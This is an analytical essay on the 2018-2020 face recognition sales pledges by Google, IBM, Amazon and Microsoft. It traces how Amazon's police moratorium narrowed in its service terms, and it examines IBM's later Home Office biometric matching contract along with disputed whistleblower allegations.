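# Do AI developers' voluntary refusals to sell survive commercial pressure?

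## The face recognition pledges and how to judge whether one survived

Face recognition software compares images of faces and estimates whether they show the same person. Between December 2018 and June 2020, four large American technology companies, Google, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, each promised to keep some form of it off the market or away from the police. No law required them to. A sales refusal is a developer's own decision to withhold a product from a class of customers or uses. A moratorium is a refusal that the developer announces as temporary, with or without an end date. These four refusals are the best documented in the AI industry, and enough time has passed to see what became of them. They are also relevant to newer limits set by frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These labs now state in their contracts what customers may not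 do with a model, and some exclude whole groups of customers.

### How the software works and how vendors sell it

People use "face recognition" loosely. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020), a paper on the ethics of auditing face recognition products, distinguishes between the tasks involved. Face detection finds a face in an image, facial analysis estimates traits such as age or sex, and verification and identification establish whose face it is.

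Face recognition can mean two operations. One-to-one matching checks whether two images show the same person, as when someone unlocks a phone. One-to-many matching searches a database of faces for the person in an image, as when a detective compares a security camera still with arrest photos. Most of the alarm about police use, and most of the pledges, concerned one-to-many matching.

Amazon's product, Rekognition, does both. It is part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business. According to AWS's *Rekognition face matching*, a technical description for customers, the software locates a face, crops and straightens it, and converts it into a "face vector", a mathematical representation of the face. It then compares two vectors and returns a similarity score between 0 and 100. The customer, not the software, decides what counts as a match, by setting a similarity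 threshold and accepting every score above it, by having a person look at the results, or by doing both. The customer also has to supply the database.

Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but more missed ones. In Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018), Patrick Grother, who runs the face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), said that the user must always set the threshold to suit the task. He also described police searches in which the threshold hardly matters. Investigators with one photograph and enough time can set it close to zero and check the ranked list of candidates by eye. His example was the suspect in the 2018 shooting at the Capital Gazette newspaper in Maryland, who would not give his name.

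An error rate that is negligible when one face is checked to unlock a door adds up in a search of many faces. An outside laboratory tested Rekognition for AWS on well-lit, unobstructed identification photos at a threshold of 95. Of six demographic groups, the one with the highest error rate had about 1.2 false matches per million comparisons of different people. At that rate, a search of a million faces would return about one wrong person on average. The rate could be higher for street camera images, which are usually less clear than identification photos.

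Vendors' main ways of selling the technology include cloud services and licensed software. With a cloud service, the customer opens an account, uploads images to the vendor's computers and receives scores. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* describe sign-up as pressing a button on the product page and creating an account. Licensed software runs on the customer's machines, so the vendor sees less of what happens after delivery and has to rely on the licence terms and its control of updates and support.

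Police can also get face matching through an integrator, a firm that builds a larger system from several suppliers' components. AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* describes how Marinus Analytics uses Rekognition in Traffic Jam, a tool with which investigators search millions of records for victims of human trafficking. Here the developer sells to Marinus, which sells to the police. The developer's refusal binds the police only if the developer requires the integrator to pass it on, through a contract term called a flow-down clause.

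### What led to the pledges

The pressure began with research on a related product, software that labels a face as male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs of this kind on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. IBM's program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. Microsoft's error rates for the same groups were 20.8% and zero, and those of the Chinese company Face++ were 34.5% and 0.8%.

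Buolamwini and Gebru studied the labelling of faces as male or female, which is facial analysis, and left face matching to future work. NIST later did some of that work. ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* cites a NIST study of 189 algorithms from 99 developers, in which one-to-many matching gave more false positives for African American women than for any other group. NIST highlighted these errors because they could lead to false accusations.

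Vendors can reduce errors, at least on tasks that auditors check. By October 2019, Raji and colleagues found accuracy gaps of half a percentage point or less between the best- and worst-served groups when Microsoft's and Amazon's products classified gender, a task on which earlier audits had published results. The gaps were about 29 points for estimating age, which those audits had not covered. Better accuracy gives a company a reason to resume sales if it stopped because its product made too many mistakes, but not if it objects to police searching crowds for faces at all.

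In June 2018 nearly 70 organisations and 19 investor groups called on Amazon to stop supplying face recognition to government, and the investors warned of damage to the share price. On 21 June employees sent the chief executive, Jeff Bezos, a letter asking him to stop selling Rekognition, the company's face recognition software, to law enforcement, according to a timeline from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2018). A month later the ACLU's Northern California branch published the results of a test in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018). In the test, which cost $12.33, the branch loaded 25,000 public arrest photos into Rekognition and searched them for every sitting member of Congress at the default settings. The software matched 28 members to someone else's arrest photo. People of colour made up about 20% of Congress and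 nearly 40% of the false matches.

Amazon replied that the default threshold of 80 was wrong for this purpose. It first said it advised police customers to use 95, then recommended 99 a day later. It also reported no misidentifications at 99 when it reran the test with a database 30 times larger. Amazon's technical point is sound, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The software erred only about once in half a million comparisons, but the 535 searches involved some 13 million comparisons, so about one member in nineteen was still wrongly identified as a suspect. Amazon's own guide to searching arrest photos, written in June 2017 with the sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, had also set the threshold at 85, lower than either figure it later recommended.

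Google made its promise that December, in a year of protest aimed mainly at Amazon. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced theirs within four days of one another, after the killing of George Floyd led to protests across the United States and abroad. Floyd, an unarmed Black man, died on 25 May 2020 after a Minneapolis police officer knelt on his neck for nearly nine minutes. Democrats in Congress introduced a police reform bill that would have limited federal use of face recognition and barred it from body cameras, as Michigan Public (2020) reported. At Microsoft, 250 employees signed a letter against police contracts, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon pauses sale of facial biometrics to police*.

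### What each company promised

Google made its pledge in one sentence near the end of a blog post about health and disaster projects in Asia, which Engadget reported the same day in *Google pledges to hold off on selling facial recognition technology* (2018). IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, made his in a letter to members of Congress, which Bernoff reprinted in full in *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*. Amazon published a two-paragraph post, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made his pledge in a live interview. *Under Pressure, Microsoft Steps Further From Facial Recognition for Police* (Bekker, 2020) gives a long transcript of it. The table sets out the original terms. An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software use a vendor's service.

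| Company and date | Refused customers | Refused product or use | Where | Until when | Stated exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 13 December 2018 | No class named, so all customers of Google Cloud | "General-purpose facial recognition APIs" | No place named | Until Google has worked through "important technology and policy questions"; no date | None |
| IBM, 8 June 2020 | No class named, so all customers | "General purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" | No place named | No end stated | None in the letter; IBM separately said it would support existing clients |
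| Amazon, 10 June 2020 | Police | Use of Amazon's face recognition technology | No place named | One year | "Organizations like" Thorn, the International Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and Marinus Analytics |
| Microsoft, 11 June 2020 | Police departments | Sale of face recognition technology | United States | Until a national law "grounded in human rights" is in place | None |

Google and IBM both limited their pledges to "general-purpose" products, and neither defined the term, so a tool built for one narrow task could fall outside the promise. Krishna also said that IBM "firmly opposes and will not condone" the use of any vendor's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. That statement drew much of the attention, but it expresses a view about uses, whereas IBM's commitment was to stop offering certain software. A representative told Axios that the company would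 no longer "market, sell or update" the products and had reached the decision over a period of months (*IBM is exiting the face recognition business*, 2020).

Amazon defined its moratorium by customer, barring police use of Rekognition. "Use" covers more than "sale" because it includes departments that already had accounts. But Amazon's post left much unclear, and six days later Jimmy Gomez, a California congressman, wrote to Bezos with questions. Gomez (2020), one of the 28 members of Congress whom Rekognition had matched to an arrest photo, asked whether Amazon would also stop selling to police departments, whether the moratorium applied to current contracts, whether it bound federal bodies such as Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and what would happen if a year passed without a federal law. Amazon's named exceptions also included Marinus Analytics. *Amazon bars police from using its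 facial recognition technology for a year* (Vanian, 2020) notes that this company works with law enforcement, so some investigators could reach Rekognition through it from the first day.

Smith's promise specified police departments in the United States, which leaves out foreign police and, on a natural reading, federal agencies. A week later, an interviewer pressed him on federal law enforcement. He would say only that no such agency was using the technology at the time and that Microsoft would not allow uses that put fundamental rights at risk, according to FedScoop's *Microsoft president won't commit to moratorium on sale of facial recognition*. The ACLU had just released emails showing that Microsoft had tried to sell its product to the Drug Enforcement Administration in 2017 and 2018. Smith also did not say who would decide whether a law was "grounded in human rights".

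Contemporary accounts made the promises sound broader than they were. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, wrote in *Tech Companies Pull Back on Face Surveillance* (2020) that Amazon was shutting out "law enforcement agencies", where Amazon had written "police". Vanian wrote in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police* (2020) that Microsoft was barring police from using its technology, but Smith had spoken of not selling it to them. A company can fall well short of the headlines without breaking its word, so the original wording has to be the standard.

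### Two questions and four outcomes

A pledge can be judged by whether the company kept it as first worded and whether the refused customer went without the technology. The company's later statements, contract terms and sales are the evidence for whether it kept the pledge. Whether the police went without the technology depends on what they later used from any supplier, and those records are scattered across thousands of agencies.

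A promise has held if the company still refuses everything it first refused, to all the same customers, or did so for the full term it announced. It has held after narrowing if the company still refuses something but has reworded the promise to permit a sale or use that the first wording ruled out. AWS, for example, now describes Amazon's moratorium as covering police use "as part of criminal investigations", a limit that was not in the June 2020 post. A promise has lapsed if the company dropped it, let it expire and resumed supply, or made a sale that it forbade. A promise has been routed around if the refused customer obtained the technology anyway. The customer may have bought the same product through an integrator or a reseller (a firm that sells another company's product to the final customer), or a comparable product from a competitor. This last outcome can accompany any of the others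 because it depends on what the customer obtained, not on whether the company kept its promise.

A developer can keep its pledge without reducing the use of face recognition. The replacement rate is the share of the refused supply that the customer gets elsewhere. The refusal reduces use by the refused supply multiplied by one minus the replacement rate. If a police department would have run 1,000 searches a month on the refused service and runs 900 of them on a rival's, the replacement rate is 90% and the refusal prevents 100 searches a month. If the developer was never going to supply the department, the refused supply is zero and the refusal prevents no searches.

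That zero was close to correct for most of the four companies. Microsoft sold face recognition to no US police department when Smith spoke, as he told his audience, according to Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). Google was declining to launch a product. IBM had removed face recognition from its public API in September 2019, nine months before Krishna's letter, according to Computer Weekly's *Technology firms come under scrutiny for ties to law enforcement*. The business had brought in little revenue, according to a CNBC report relayed in Reuters' *IBM exits facial recognition business, calls for police reform* (2020). Amazon had more to give up because it had a known police user, in Washington County. The replacement rate was also unlikely to be low, since NEC and Clearview AI both said they would keep serving American law enforcement.

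Smith made the same point against his own promise. If "all of the responsible companies" ceded the market to firms unwilling to take a stand, he said, Black Americans would be no better served, and only Congress could guarantee protection. The argument suited Microsoft, which was promoting its own model of regulation and supporting a California bill that the ACLU was fighting. Even so, it fairly describes how other sellers can replace those that refuse. Replacement can even make matters worse if the police switch to a less accurate product, and Microsoft's algorithms had ranked first or second on most measures in NIST's 2018 tests, among submissions from about 150 companies.

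A refusal can also affect the debate over regulation, which neither question measures. The sociologist Peter Fussey, who had studied face recognition trials by London's Metropolitan Police, told a conference that whatever IBM's motive, its exit made it harder to dismiss regulation as "anti-innovation". But Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future called Amazon's moratorium a public relations stunt and predicted that the company would spend the year improving its algorithms and then lobby for rules that let it profit.

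## Amazon's moratorium and how its scope narrowed

In June 2020 Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on "police use" of its face recognition. It extended the ban indefinitely in May 2021, and Rekognition's terms of service still contained it in May 2026. But the ban in those terms is narrower than the one Amazon announced. It applies only when police departments use a single Rekognition feature in criminal investigations.

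### From the announcement to the terms of service

When Amazon announced a one-year ban on police use of its Rekognition software on 10 June 2020, it did not define "police" or limit the ban to particular kinds of police work. It hoped the year would give Congress time to pass rules. The trade press read the announcement as a general ban. CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year* called it a change of course, because AWS's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had defended police use of the software that February. According to CRN, AWS hoped to resume sales once Congress had done more to regulate abuses.

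The AWS Service Terms, a long public document that Amazon edits often, set out what customers may do with Rekognition. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* used archived copies of the terms on the Wayback Machine to find out when the moratorium was added. It is absent from a copy dated 24 June 2020 and appears, limited to criminal investigations, in copies from 26 June onwards. Amazon therefore narrowed its promise about two weeks after making it, and left the original post unchanged.

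In the archived copies, Amazon's terms went from having no moratorium to having a narrow one. The broader wording appeared only in the announcement, and the copies do not show Amazon deleting a broader clause from the terms.

Amazon may have taken the moratorium's limit from its older terms. In its 2022 proxy statement, the company said that it had rewritten its terms for law enforcement in early 2020, before the moratorium, after consulting law enforcement customers, civil society groups and others. It gave the example of a disclosure rule for agencies that use Rekognition "in connection with criminal investigations", the same phrase that limits the moratorium. If whoever added the moratorium reused the wording of neighbouring clauses out of habit, the narrowing was not a deliberate retreat, but it has the same effect on what police may do.

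Amazon extended the moratorium in May 2021 without giving an end date or, as Computer Weekly noted, an explanation. It probably extended the ban because Congress had not passed the rules Amazon said it was waiting for. But Amazon did not name a condition for ending the ban, as Microsoft had when it said it would wait for a national law, so Amazon can lift it whenever it chooses and outsiders can't tell what would lead it to do so.

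The proxy statement also contains a short history of the moratorium. In it, Amazon told shareholders that in June 2020 AWS had stopped police departments from using Rekognition's face comparison feature in connection with criminal investigations. This account is true of the terms as they stood on 26 June, but it omits the broader moratorium that Amazon had announced on 10 June.

The moratorium was still in force on 11 May 2026, as clause 50.9.1 of AWS's Service Terms. In it, AWS states that Amazon "has implemented a moratorium" on police departments' use of face comparison in connection with criminal investigations, but exempts use "to help identify or locate missing persons". The wording is odd for a contract because AWS only reports that a moratorium exists, whereas elsewhere in the same section it tells customers what they "may not" do. The clause gives no end date and does not define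 a police department.

In April 2026 AWS closed two Rekognition features to new customers, a decision about its product range that was unrelated to the moratorium. By August 2026 it had edited section 50 again to add a new product, and Rekognition remained on its list of AI services.

### Who and what each wording leaves out

The table compares the announcement with the May 2026 clause. The last two rows list the customers and features that each wording does not restrict.

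| | Announcement, 10 June 2020 | Service Terms, 11 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Barred customers | "Police" | "Police departments" |
| Barred technology | "Amazon's facial recognition technology" | Rekognition's "face comparison feature" |
| Barred purposes | All | Criminal investigations |
| Exceptions | "Organizations like" Thorn, the International Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and Marinus Analytics | Any search for missing persons, including by police |
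| Duration | One year | No end date |
| Customers outside the ban | Companies, charities and armed forces; federal agencies unclear | Companies, charities and armed forces; probably federal agencies; sheriffs' offices unclear |
| Features outside the ban | Those that do not involve faces, such as labelling objects | Those, plus facial analysis and celebrity recognition; face search unclear |

Neither wording covers armed forces, so neither ruled out military use of Rekognition. Leaked documents indicate that the Israeli military used it on photographs of Palestinians, according to IBTimes UK's *Israeli Military Uploaded 3.5 Million Photos of Palestinians to Amazon* (2026).

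The change from "police" to "police departments" matters most for federal agencies such as the FBI, which few people would call a police department even though many would call its agents police. Sheriffs' offices are a less clear case. The office in Washington County, Oregon, which helped Amazon write its guide to searching arrest photos, does police work but is not called a police department.

AWS could have used a wider term in the moratorium. The clause directly before it, 50.8, applies to any "Law Enforcement Agency", which AWS defines as a government entity whose main purpose is "criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution". The FBI fits that definition, and AWS links to an FBI statement as an example of how an agency might tell the public about its use of face recognition.

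Clause 50.8 sets conditions for agencies that use face comparison in criminal investigations:

- If acting on an identification could affect someone's civil liberties, a trained person must first examine the evidence independently and make the decision.
- The agency must train the staff who use the results.
- It may not use Rekognition for sustained surveillance of a specific person without an independent review, such as a court order, unless someone faces a threat of death or serious harm.
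- It must publish a description of how it uses face recognition and of its safeguards.

AWS thus sets rules in one clause for work that it appears to forbid in the next. The clauses may apply to different bodies, so that federal agencies could run investigative searches if they met the conditions, while police departments could not run them at all. Or clause 50.8 may be left over from the early 2020 terms, and Amazon may have kept it to apply to police again when the moratorium ends. The text fits both explanations, and under either one, the terms do not clearly bar a federal agency from using face comparison to look for a suspect.

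The narrower description of the technology raises a similar problem. In its Rekognition FAQ, AWS lists face comparison separately from face search, which is one-to-many matching. If "face comparison feature" meant only one-to-one matching, police could keep searching databases of arrest photos, and the moratorium would prohibit almost nothing.

The wording of the terms is evidence against such a literal reading. AWS exempts the use of face comparison to "identify" missing persons, and an agency that does not know who someone is usually has to search a database to find out. Clause 50.8 also treats face comparison as a tool for identifying people. The moratorium therefore probably covers face search. It does not cover facial analysis, which is often also called face recognition, so a police department could still use facial analysis to filter camera footage for, say, young men.

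Limiting the moratorium to criminal investigations allows some harmless uses, such as a police department using one-to-one matching to let its own officers into a building, which the announcement barred if read literally. But the limit also leaves room for uses that worried the protesters of 2020. A department could argue that it was not investigating a crime when it scanned a crowd before any crime had taken place or identified people at a peaceful demonstration.

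The exception for missing persons changed too. Amazon's announcement exempted organisations that help trafficking victims and missing children. Under the terms, the exception depends on the purpose of the search, so police departments can use it themselves. The software does the same thing whether an officer is looking for a missing teenager or a burglary suspect.

### The FBI's Project Tyr

In January 2024 the news site FedScoop found Rekognition in the US Justice Department's inventory of AI uses. The FBI was using the software in Project Tyr. According to Computer Weekly, the department wrote that Rekognition could extract information from "lawfully acquired images and videos". The FBI would customise it to find items containing "nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information".

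The entry describes ready-made software that the FBI bought from a third party, and does not explicitly mention face recognition. At the time, the bureau had not decided where the training data would come from or which AI techniques it would use. Finding weapons in seized video does not require face matching, but "other identifying information" could include faces.

The FBI's account settings would determine which Rekognition functions it could use. Rekognition offers its functions through separate APIs, and a customer needs permission to call each one. Computer Weekly gave the example of DetectLabels, which names the objects in a picture. A customer with permission for only that function cannot get information about people's faces.

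Computer Weekly asked the FBI which functions it could use and whether they included face recognition. The bureau declined to comment on the story. Computer Weekly also asked Amazon whether the moratorium covered federal agencies, whether the company had restricted the FBI's access to the face functions, and whether state or local police could reach those functions through the FBI.

Amazon's spokesperson answered none of these questions directly. The spokesperson restated the moratorium in its narrow form, said it was "false" to suggest that Amazon had relaxed the moratorium, and pointed out that Rekognition has many features that do not involve faces. The spokesperson added that nothing in the inventory indicated that the FBI was "violating the moratorium in any way".

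That last statement is correct. If the FBI used Rekognition only to find weapons and nudity, that use would not have breached even the June 2020 announcement, which concerned face recognition. But the statement doesn't show whether Amazon believes that the moratorium covers the FBI and the FBI is complying, or that the FBI was never covered. Congressman Jimmy Gomez had asked the company about federal agencies on 16 June 2020, ten days before the limit to criminal investigations appeared in the archived terms. Computer Weekly asked again after FedScoop's discovery and still got no answer.

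### Charles Forrest's allegations

Project Tyr is on the official record, but the most serious claims that Amazon broke the moratorium outright come from a former employee, and no court has tested them. Charles Forrest, a senior account manager at AWS in Britain until the company dismissed him in June 2023, alleged that AWS had supplied Rekognition to British police despite the moratorium and to a Russian company despite sanctions.

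The police allegations appeared in documents from his case that Biometric Update had not verified. Its June 2024 article, *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*, reported the documents' claims that Britain's Police National Database had run Amazon's face recognition "against its entire dataset of millions of UK Police mugshots" and that Rekognition was in use in police body cameras and at a young offenders' institute. Biometric Update found some of the claims too broad because they seemed to treat any purchase from AWS as a purchase of Rekognition. AWS sells many other services that customers can buy without Rekognition.

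Even if true, not all of the allegations would break Amazon's promise. Running face recognition across millions of arrest photos for criminal investigations would break even the narrow clause, since neither wording is limited to the United States. Body cameras would break the clause only if police matched faces in the footage for criminal investigations. A young offenders' institute is not a police department, so its use of Rekognition would fall outside the clause and probably outside the announcement.

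Amazon's first response was muddled, according to Biometric Update, and focused on the moratorium being voluntary rather than legally required. A spokesman then denied by email that the company had breached its moratorium on "the police use of our facial recognition technology". That phrase is close to the original announcement and much broader than the wording Amazon had used about the FBI.

In February 2025, Biometric Update's *Amazon firm* cited a Financial Times report that British police kept and used Rekognition after the moratorium began. Biometric Update added that Amazon had never publicly promised to deactivate existing police accounts. That is a weak defence, because Amazon had announced a ban on use, not just on new sales. But the report, as Biometric Update relays it, concerns Rekognition in general, and police who used the software to find objects in video would have broken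 neither version of the promise.

The allegation about Russia concerns VisionLabs, a face recognition firm owned by the telecoms company MTS. GMB London's *Amazon workers walkout over pathetic pay offer*, a statement from Forrest's trade union, sets out his claim that Amazon broke British sanctions by selling its technology to VisionLabs after the invasion of Ukraine. Forrest said Amazon had sacked him for reporting this and other matters. Morning Star's *Amazon sacked GMB whistleblower* reported from the tribunal that Amazon denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for gross misconduct. Biometric Update reported that Amazon also said it had no record of a transaction with VisionLabs, and noted a rival account in which an unknown firm had bought the software from AWS and resold it.

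Even if a sale to VisionLabs had been proven, it would not have broken the moratorium, because VisionLabs is a company, not a police force. It would have breached sanctions law, which applies to Amazon regardless of its voluntary commitments.

Forrest's litigation produced several rulings, some of which are easy to mistake for findings about Rekognition. He brought his first claim in November 2022, while still working for AWS, alleging disability discrimination and retaliation for whistleblowing. He brought further claims after his dismissal. In July 2023 a judge struck out the first claim (ended it without a trial) because Forrest had not completed a list of the issues in dispute.

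In June 2024, in *Mr C Forrest v Amazon Web Services EMEASARL UK Branch Others*, Forrest asked the Employment Tribunal to strike out the defences of AWS and the 15 people he was also suing. He argued that hidden data in Amazon's files showed that the company or its lawyers had forged and backdated documents. AWS and the others asked the tribunal to strike out only his claims against four of those people and one separate allegation about a letter. Employment Judge Brown refused both requests. The judge did not accept, at that stage, that there was evidence of fraud, and left the disputed facts to a full hearing.

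A year later Forrest won an appeal in *Charlie Forrest v Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL UK Branch* (2025), where Mr Justice Griffiths of the Employment Appeal Tribunal reinstated the first claim. He ruled that the judge who struck it out should have considered whether a fair trial was still possible and should first have given Forrest a final deadline. The ruling was on procedure, and neither it nor Judge Brown's decision mentions Rekognition or VisionLabs.

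The full hearing of his dismissal claims was due to run from 12 June to 1 August 2025. That November, *Amazon Web Services Manager Loses Whistleblowing Claim* (Beaver, 2025) reported that a tribunal had rejected as "not well-founded" a former AWS senior account manager's claim that the company had unfairly ousted him for whistleblowing. The man had raised what he saw as a conflict of interest in how AWS handled a separate employment dispute. He was very probably Forrest, because the job title and timing match, and Forrest had argued in his first case that AWS's commercial relationship with the Ministry of Justice gave it an unfair advantage.

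Forrest therefore seems to have lost his main case, but the loss does not settle whether British police used Rekognition. As Biometric Update had pointed out, the tribunal was considering how Amazon had treated an employee, and Forrest did not have to prove any illegal sale to win. No one has proven the allegations about the police and VisionLabs or tested Amazon's denials.

### Whether Amazon relaxed its promise

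Amazon's claim that it never relaxed the moratorium holds if measured from 26 June 2020. The earliest archived terms that mention the moratorium already limit it to criminal investigations, and the company later replaced the one-year ban with an indefinite one. Amazon also kept the ban after political pressure for it had faded. In early 2025, Biometric Update observed that the US government was dismantling privacy rules and that such promises only reduced a company's profits. The clause was still in Amazon's terms more than a year later.

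Measured against the 10 June post, the critics are right that Amazon narrowed its promise. The public, Congress and Amazon's own employees heard a ban on "police use". Amazon could reply that a two-paragraph post has no room for definitions and that the terms merely supplied them. That reasonably explains "face comparison feature", which is roughly what most people mean by police face recognition. It does not explain the limit to criminal investigations or the permission for police to search for missing persons. Readers could not have guessed either from the post, because Amazon listed exceptions there but none for the police.

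The moratorium should be judged against Amazon's announcement, because that was the company's public promise and what relieved the pressure on it. By that standard, the moratorium has held, but in a narrower form. At least until May 2026, Amazon still refused to let police departments match faces to find suspects, the use at the centre of the protests. It had also permitted uses that the announcement ruled out.

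It is unclear how much those permissions have mattered in practice. No police force is confirmed to have used Rekognition's face matching in a way that the clause allows but the announcement forbade. The FBI may never have used it to match a face, and the reports about British police don't establish which features the police used or why.

The narrowing has made a breach harder to prove, though. Under the announcement, a critic needed to show only that police had used Amazon's face recognition. Under the clause, the critic must show that a police department used face comparison, rather than another Rekognition feature, to investigate a crime rather than to find a missing person. Those facts are in police files and customer accounts, which outsiders rarely see.

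## What became of the IBM, Microsoft and Google promises

Outsiders rarely see the records needed to tell whether anyone broke Amazon's moratorium, but IBM's disputed sale is public. In June 2023 IBM signed a £54.7 million contract with Britain's Home Office, the interior ministry, for a system whose last stage is face matching for law enforcement. The dispute is about what IBM had promised. Microsoft turned its promise into rules for customers, and Google continued to withhold a product it had never launched.

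### What IBM meant by "general purpose"

In its letter to Congress, IBM (2020) wrote that it "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". The promise covers only "general purpose" software, which suggests software that a customer can use for any task rather than a system built for one buyer. It is also limited to "IBM" software, which leaves out anything that IBM might install for another vendor.

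The sentence in IBM's letter covers only what IBM offers, and only one kind of software. Many people understood it as a broader promise, partly because IBM's own staff described it more broadly. Christopher Padilla, IBM's vice-president for government and regulatory affairs, announced on Twitter the same day that the company's chief executive had declared "a sunset of facial recognition products", in a post that ASIS International reproduced. BuzzFeed News' *Amazon, IBM, And Microsoft Won't Say Which Police Departments* reported that IBM would stop offering, developing and researching face recognition. A year later Crockford and Takei, writing for the ACLU, called IBM's announcement the most impressive of the three made that week, because they took it to mean that IBM would stop making and selling the systems altogether.

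The US Commerce Department asked in July 2020 whether companies should need a licence to export face recognition. Three months after the letter, Padilla answered that the government should focus on "one to many" systems, which could be used to pick out dissidents, as Shepardson (2020) reported in *IBM Says U.S. Should Adopt New Export Controls on Facial Recognition Systems*. IBM asked for new controls on these systems and for export rules that reflected each country's human rights record. According to Digital Watch's *IBM advocates for US to limit facial recognition exports*, it also wanted other governments to adopt the controls through bodies such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among about 40 states. The company described one-to-many matching as the type of face recognition "most likely to be used for mass surveillance, racial profiling" and other abuses.

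Critics later held that description against IBM, but the company had made it while asking Washington for a law to restrict exports to repressive governments. IBM did not promise to stop supplying one-to-many systems itself. The description is still evidence that IBM considered these systems the most open to abuse, and less than three years later it agreed to help build one.

### IBM's contracts with the Home Office

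IBM was an established Home Office supplier before it made any promise. In 2019 it managed the Immigration and Asylum Biometric System (IABS), while Northrop Grumman managed IDENT1, the police fingerprint system, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Office reviewing bids for biometric system management contract*.

Later in 2020, the Home Office gave IBM a £7 million extension of an existing contract without a competitive tender. According to Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database*, IBM was to supply an interface and platform for the National Law Enforcement Data Service, a planned single point of access to police, driver and immigration records. Users would search for matches with the algorithm of the Police National Database, which holds arrest photos. IBM was therefore helping police to search biometric records within months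 of its letter to Congress, though apparently without selling them its own matching software. It had said in June that it would keep supporting existing clients.

The larger contract began with a tender in April 2022. A few days earlier, Rycroft and Smallwood had appointed an official to run the Home Office's biometrics work. Their *Home Office biometrics programme* (2022) listed "use of facial matching by law enforcement" among the new capabilities he had to deliver. The tender notice, *Biometrics Matcher Platform and associated Services* (Home Office, 2022), included the same aim, so IBM knew about it before bidding. The department estimated the contract's value at £49.8 million and planned to invite up to five bidders.

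The Home Office received two tenders and signed with IBM on 28 June 2023, according to its award notice (Home Office, 2023). The notice gave the price as £65.7 million excluding tax. Four days after publication, the Home Office (2023) corrected this to £54.7 million because the first figure had included tax.

The platform takes a fingerprint or a face image, passes it to matching software and returns the result to the system that asked. IBM provides the computing infrastructure and a "matcher service bus", a layer of software that applies the rules for each kind of search and connects the matching software to everything else. The Home Office divided the project into five stages:

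1. IBM takes over the existing platform from the previous supplier, including a police search that compares fingermarks from crime scenes with prints on file.
2. IBM adds the other police fingerprint searches, and the Home Office retires the old fingerprint algorithm.
3. Immigration records move from IABS to the platform. This stage installs a face matching algorithm, and the Home Office called it "an enabler" for police face matching.
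4. Records from the passport office, the settlement scheme for EU citizens and the new border system follow, using the same face algorithm.
5. The platform provides face matching for law enforcement.

The first two stages involve only fingerprints, and the fourth serves passports and immigration. But the Home Office had already designed the third stage partly to prepare for police face matching.

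### IBM's defence and the critics' reply

In *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, Wilding compared the contract with the 2020 letter and asked IBM to explain. Its spokesman, Imtiaz Mufti, denied any conflict, saying that IBM still offered no general-purpose face recognition and still opposed its use for mass surveillance. He said the platform helped police and immigration staff identify suspects by checking them against a database of fingerprints and photos. It could not accept video, which a system would typically need to pick faces out of a crowd.

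A system that cannot take in video cannot do live face recognition, which scans everyone who walks past a camera. But British police more often want to identify someone after the event. The Home Office's *accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) explains that officers compare images from security cameras, phones, doorbells or social media with photos of people under arrest. An officer can save a still from a video and submit that, so the platform could help to identify people filmed at a demonstration, one at a time.

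Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher at Amnesty International, argued that no use of one-to-many matching is compatible with human rights law and that IBM should stop selling it. If he is right, the contract contradicts the letter's statement that IBM opposes technology used to violate human rights. But IBM never accepted his premise. It had called one-to-many matching the type "most likely" to be abused, which implies that some uses are acceptable. Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear* pointed out that border and police agencies in dozens of countries use one-to-many matching.

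Mahmoudi's other demand, that IBM honour its statements about sunsetting these tools, has a firmer basis. Padilla himself had used the word "sunset" about face recognition products, without the qualifier "general purpose". Kojo Kyerewaa of Black Lives Matter UK accused IBM of stepping "over the body and memory of George Floyd" to win the contract. His complaint is about IBM having made its promise in the wake of Floyd's death, so it stands however IBM defines "general purpose".

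IBM could have settled the narrower argument by defining the term, but Biometric Update found that the company had used it in a policy paper without a definition. Defining it after the contract was signed would have looked like changing the commitment to fit the contract. The original letter had also disappeared from IBM's website. TechSpot used archived copies to date its removal to early 2022, shortly before or around the time of the Home Office tender. The timing is suspicious but proves little, since companies often remove old pages and IBM's spokesman was still citing the commitment in 2023.

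### Where the contract stands

The contract's initial term runs until 27 June 2028, according to BidStats' *Biometric Matcher Platform and associated Services*, and the Home Office can extend it year by year until 2031. The Home Office has also kept buying other IBM software. In 2024 it awarded IBM an unadvertised £6.0 million contract for two years' support of IBM products in its biometric systems (Home Office, 2024). BidSonar (2026), which tracks public contracts, lists a further £4.9 million award for licences and support in May 2026. The 2024 notice describes business-processing software, development tools and security functions, so it is not evidence that IBM has returned to selling face recognition software.

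Rycroft and Smallwood had expected the wider biometrics programme to close by September 2024, but the Home Office described it as still "in its final years" in a job advertisement in spring 2026.

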